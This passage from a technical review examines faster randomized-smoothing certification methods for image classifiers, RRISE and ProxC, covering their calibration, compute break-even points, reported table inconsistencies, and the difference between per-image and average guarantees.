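For a new image, RRISE certifies the radius σ Φ⁻¹(q − δ) if q − δ is above one half. The surrogate's class is then also the smoothed classifier's class, because two classes cannot both have more than half of the votes. RRISE therefore doesn't need a separate vote to choose the class.

This procedure is an example of conformal calibration, which uses errors on past examples to limit the error on the next one. It assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so its overestimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. With 1,000 held-out images and γ = 0.249, δ is the 752nd smallest overestimate, and the new image's overestimate exceeds δ with probability at most 24.9%. Adding β = 0.1% gives the 25% failure probability used in the main experiments.

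Because every image gets the same margin δ, no radius can exceed σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). This limit is about 2.1σ on CIFAR-10, where the margin was 0.02, and about 1.0σ on CIFAR-100, where it was 0.16. Sampling can certify a radius of 3.6σ at the same failure level if 10,000 copies all get the same class.

### What stricter confidence costs

Park and colleagues report that RRISE's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of that of smoothing with 10,000 copies on all four datasets. The largest gap is on CIFAR-100, where RRISE reaches 33.91% and smoothing reaches 34.75%.

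The results table lists the same certified accuracy for RRISE at every failure level, which contradicts the paper's definition of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at the 1% level, the margin is 0.76, so q − δ cannot exceed 0.24 and RRISE cannot certify any image. The table still gives 33.91%, apparently because the margin was not subtracted. At the 25% level, the omission should matter little on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the margin is at most 0.02, but it could matter on the two harder datasets.

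Other figures in the tables allow a correction when the margin is above 0.25. Every certified image then has q − δ between 0.5 and 0.75, and Park and colleagues report the share of images in that range and the share of those that the surrogate classifies correctly. Multiplying the two shares gives the last column below.

| Dataset | Margin at 25% failure | Margin at 1% failure | Certified accuracy listed | Certified accuracy implied at 1% |
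|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | 27.4% | 0% |

Stricter confidence affects sampling much less. With 10,000 copies and p near one half, the lower bound lies about 0.003 below the observed share at the 25% level and about 0.015 below it at the 0.1% level, so only images very close to the threshold lose their certificates. Using more copies can also reduce this gap, whereas RRISE's margin depends on the surrogate's largest errors.

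The surrogate's starting weights strongly affect those errors. When Park and colleagues retrained the whole network for CIFAR-100, the margin at the 25% level was 0.00 if training started from the base classifier's weights and 0.73 if it started from random weights. Their calibrated version of the earlier surrogate, which also started from random weights, needed a margin of 0.98. It therefore cannot certify any CIFAR-100 image, although their table lists 17.76% for it.

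RRISE's stated failure probability also does not apply to images that an attacker has already altered, because they do not come from the same source as the held-out images. In addition, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the answer of the surrogate, an ordinary network run without added noise. An attacker might find a small change that makes the surrogate confident in a wrong class. The guarantee is therefore better suited to assessing unaltered images than to defending a system that receives altered ones.

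### When the precomputation pays off

RRISE breaks even once the passes it saves on new images equal the passes it used in advance:

number of queries = advance passes / (passes per query without RRISE − 1).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 10,000 copies each, computing the vote shares takes 500 million passes. RRISE then saves 9,999 passes per query, so it breaks even after about 50,000 queries. On Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many training images, it breaks even after about 100,000. If each training image gets as many copies as a query would have needed, the break-even point is roughly the number of training images.

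The published calculation slightly understates the compute needed for training. For CIFAR-10 it adds only 42,924 passes (146 rounds of training × 98 batches × 3 passes), but each batch contains 512 images, so the true figure could be as high as 22 million. The calculation also omits the sampling for the margin, which would take 10 million passes for 1,000 images with 10,000 copies each. Including both raises the break-even point from 50,010 to about 53,000 queries.

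RRISE takes longer to produce a net saving over a method that already uses fewer copies. The next table compares RRISE with the pilot-sample method from the same experiments, at allowed radius losses of 1% and 5%.

| Dataset | Break-even against 10,000 copies | Against pilot method, 1% loss | Against pilot method, 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 60,000 | 94,000 | 276,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 85,000 | 211,000 |
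| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 212,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 180,000 | 425,000 |

The 1% column comes from applying the formula to the measured pass counts. Park and colleagues report the last column as the break-even points for the 1% setting, but its figures match the pass counts of the 5% setting.

Using fewer copies per training image would reduce the computation RRISE needs in advance. Its listed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.38% with 500 copies and 70.26% with 10,000. With 500, computing the vote shares takes 25 million passes, and RRISE's total computation matches that of 10,000-copy smoothing after fewer than 5,000 queries. But ordinary smoothing also did as well with 500 copies as with 10,000 on this accuracy measure, which counts any radius above zero. RRISE again needs at least 50,000 queries to match the total computation of 500-copy smoothing.

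The times measured by Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar figure. Their sampling took 180 to 190 hours, and ordinary certification took 11.5 seconds per image, so the method has to certify roughly 58,000 images to make up for the sampling time alone.

A new base classifier or noise level requires new vote shares. For small changes to the network, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues proposed reusing old certificates instead, in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2024). If the old network returns a class with probability at least p, and the two networks disagree on at most a fraction d of noisy copies, the new network returns that class with probability at least p − d.

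Suppose 100,000 copies gave a lower bound of 0.989 for the old network, and the new network agrees with it on all 1,000 copies tested. At 99.9% confidence, d is then at most 0.007, so the new network has a lower bound of 0.982 and a certified radius of 2.1σ. A fresh test of the new network with 1,000 copies would typically certify about 2.0σ if p is 0.99. The two error probabilities add up to 0.2%, but the guarantee still holds for each image separately.

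### ProxC: accepting or rejecting with one noisy copy

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, only decides whether to accept an image at one chosen radius r, without estimating p. It first finds the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, as in ordinary smoothing. It then runs the base classifier on one more noisy copy and accepts the image if the score for that label is above a threshold λ.

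To set λ, the program runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. If smoothing certifies an image, accepting it is safe, apart from the small error probability of smoothing itself. The program counts the other images that the one-copy test would accept, and picks the lowest λ for which

(1 + count) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where n is the number of calibration images and α is the error rate the user will tolerate, 5% in the main tests.

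The limit on the right is lower than α because an attacker can alter an image to make acceptance more likely. Since the test adds Gaussian noise, the smoothing formula bounds how much a change of size r can raise that probability. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%, and an attack can raise an average rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. With 500 calibration images, the test may accept at most 12 that smoothing did not certify.

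The guarantee therefore covers altered images, unlike RRISE's. Even if an attacker makes the worst possible change of size r to every future image, the test accepts a changed prediction on at most 5% of images on average.

The limit falls quickly as the radius grows, to 1.6% at 0.25, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With 500 calibration images, the left side of the inequality is at least 0.2% even if the count is zero, so the test rejects every image at radius 0.75. The ProxC-H version avoids this by using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to measure how often the test would accept it. With a vision transformer (a large image classifier) on ImageNet, ProxC-H raised the share of accepted images from 37.5% to 49.8% at radius 0.5, and from zero to 38.9% at 0.75.

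Calibrating ProxC takes far fewer passes than training RRISE's surrogate. Calibration on 500 images, with 2,000 passes each, takes about a million passes. Each query then saves 1,949 passes compared with full smoothing, so the savings offset the calibration after about 513 queries.

### A mean that describes no single image

Users can either rely on ProxC alone or run the full smoothing certificate whenever the test rejects an image. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared both options with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14. The pass counts in the table include the 50 passes for the label.

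| Method | Images certified or accepted | Mean passes per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 | for each image |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 51 | on average |
| ProxC with smoothing as fallback | 72.35% | 829 | on average |

The fallback option accepts 72.35% of all images, while smoothing certifies 70.06%. The additional 2.29% are images that smoothing cannot certify, though some of them may still be robust.

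No image takes 829 passes, because once the label is known, an accepted image needs one pass and a rejected image needs 1,951, of which 1,950 are for smoothing. If s is the share of rejected images, the mean is 1 + 1,950s. Setting this equal to the reported 779 passes for certification gives s = 39.9%, which matches the rejection rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues list beside it. But in their main table ProxC accepts 56.11% of images, which implies a rejection rate of 43.9% and a mean of 857 passes. The two rejection rates may come from different calibration sets.

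A larger radius sends more images to the fallback:

| Radius | Share rejected by the test | Mean passes, including label | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2% | 523 | 3.8 |
| 0.14 | 39.9% | 829 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 50.9% | 1,042 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 1,512 | 1.3 |

Most images take 51 passes at radius 0.14 and 2,001 at radius 0.5. The same image can also take 51 passes in one run and 2,001 in another, because acceptance depends on a single random copy.

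About 63% of the fallback passes are spent on images that smoothing fails to certify. This follows from the main table, where 43.9% of images go to the fallback and smoothing then fails to certify 27.7% of all images. Stopping early on clear failures would avoid many of these passes, and Zargarbashi and colleagues list it as future work.

Early stopping also weakens the case for ProxC at small radii. Certifying a radius of 0.14, or 0.28σ, requires proving that p is above 0.61. Voráček's betting method can do this at 99.9% confidence after 19 unanimous copies. The most stable images would then need 69 passes, including the 50 copies for the label, for a guarantee that holds for each image, compared with 51 for ProxC. Images with p closer to 0.61 would need many more, so the average saving depends on how many there are. Zargarbashi and colleagues did not test this alternative.

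### Guarantees for each image and guarantees on average

Ordinary smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning its 0.1% limit on false certificates holds for every image. RRISE and ProxC give marginal guarantees, which limit the error rate averaged over future images.

Suppose 5% of a road camera's photographs are taken at night. A test that wrongly accepts every night photograph but no daytime ones has an average error rate of 5%, so it meets a 5% limit even though it always fails at night. RRISE's errors also persist across runs. Its surrogate uses no random noise, so if it overestimates the radius for an image, it returns the same overestimate every time. Smoothing draws new noisy copies of the image on each run, so its estimate can vary.

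Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how ProxC's errors were distributed across CIFAR-10 classes at radius 0.25, counting an error whenever the test accepted an image that smoothing had not certified. The four vehicle classes (airplanes, cars, ships and trucks) make up 40% of the images but had 60% of the errors.

Cats had fewer errors than any of the vehicles, but only because the test accepted few cats. Of the cat images it accepted, 10.4% were errors, compared with 3.8% for ships. A user who sees that the test has accepted a cat needs to know this rate, which ProxC does not limit.

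In a test on news texts with up to five inserted words, ProxC accepted only 4.5% of the texts. Its error rate, measured over all texts, was 3.3%. This was within the 5% limit, but it means that nearly three quarters of the accepted texts had no smoothing certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that the weaker guarantee is often worth accepting for the computation it saves. Most inputs have not been attacked, unlabelled calibration images are easy to collect, and thousands of passes per input take too long on large models. They suggest using ProxC to audit large datasets, monitor robustness or decide which inputs need the full certificate, since a known average error rate can be enough for these uses. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images, ProxC's measured error rate stayed below 2% at every radius.

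ProxC's guarantee is much less useful when someone can choose which images to submit, because it covers an attacker who alters each image but not one who controls which images arrive. Someone who submits only images from a class with a high error rate can push the average above 5%. A change in the source of the images, such as a new camera, can do the same. Even without such a change, a particular calibration set can give a rate above 5%, because the limit is an average over possible calibration sets. In one ImageNet test at radius zero, the measured rate was 5.8%.

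A separate threshold for each class would limit the error rate within each class but would require far more calibration images. At radius 0.25, each class needs at least 62 images before the test can accept anything. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet would therefore require at least 62,000 images and about 124 million passes before the first query.
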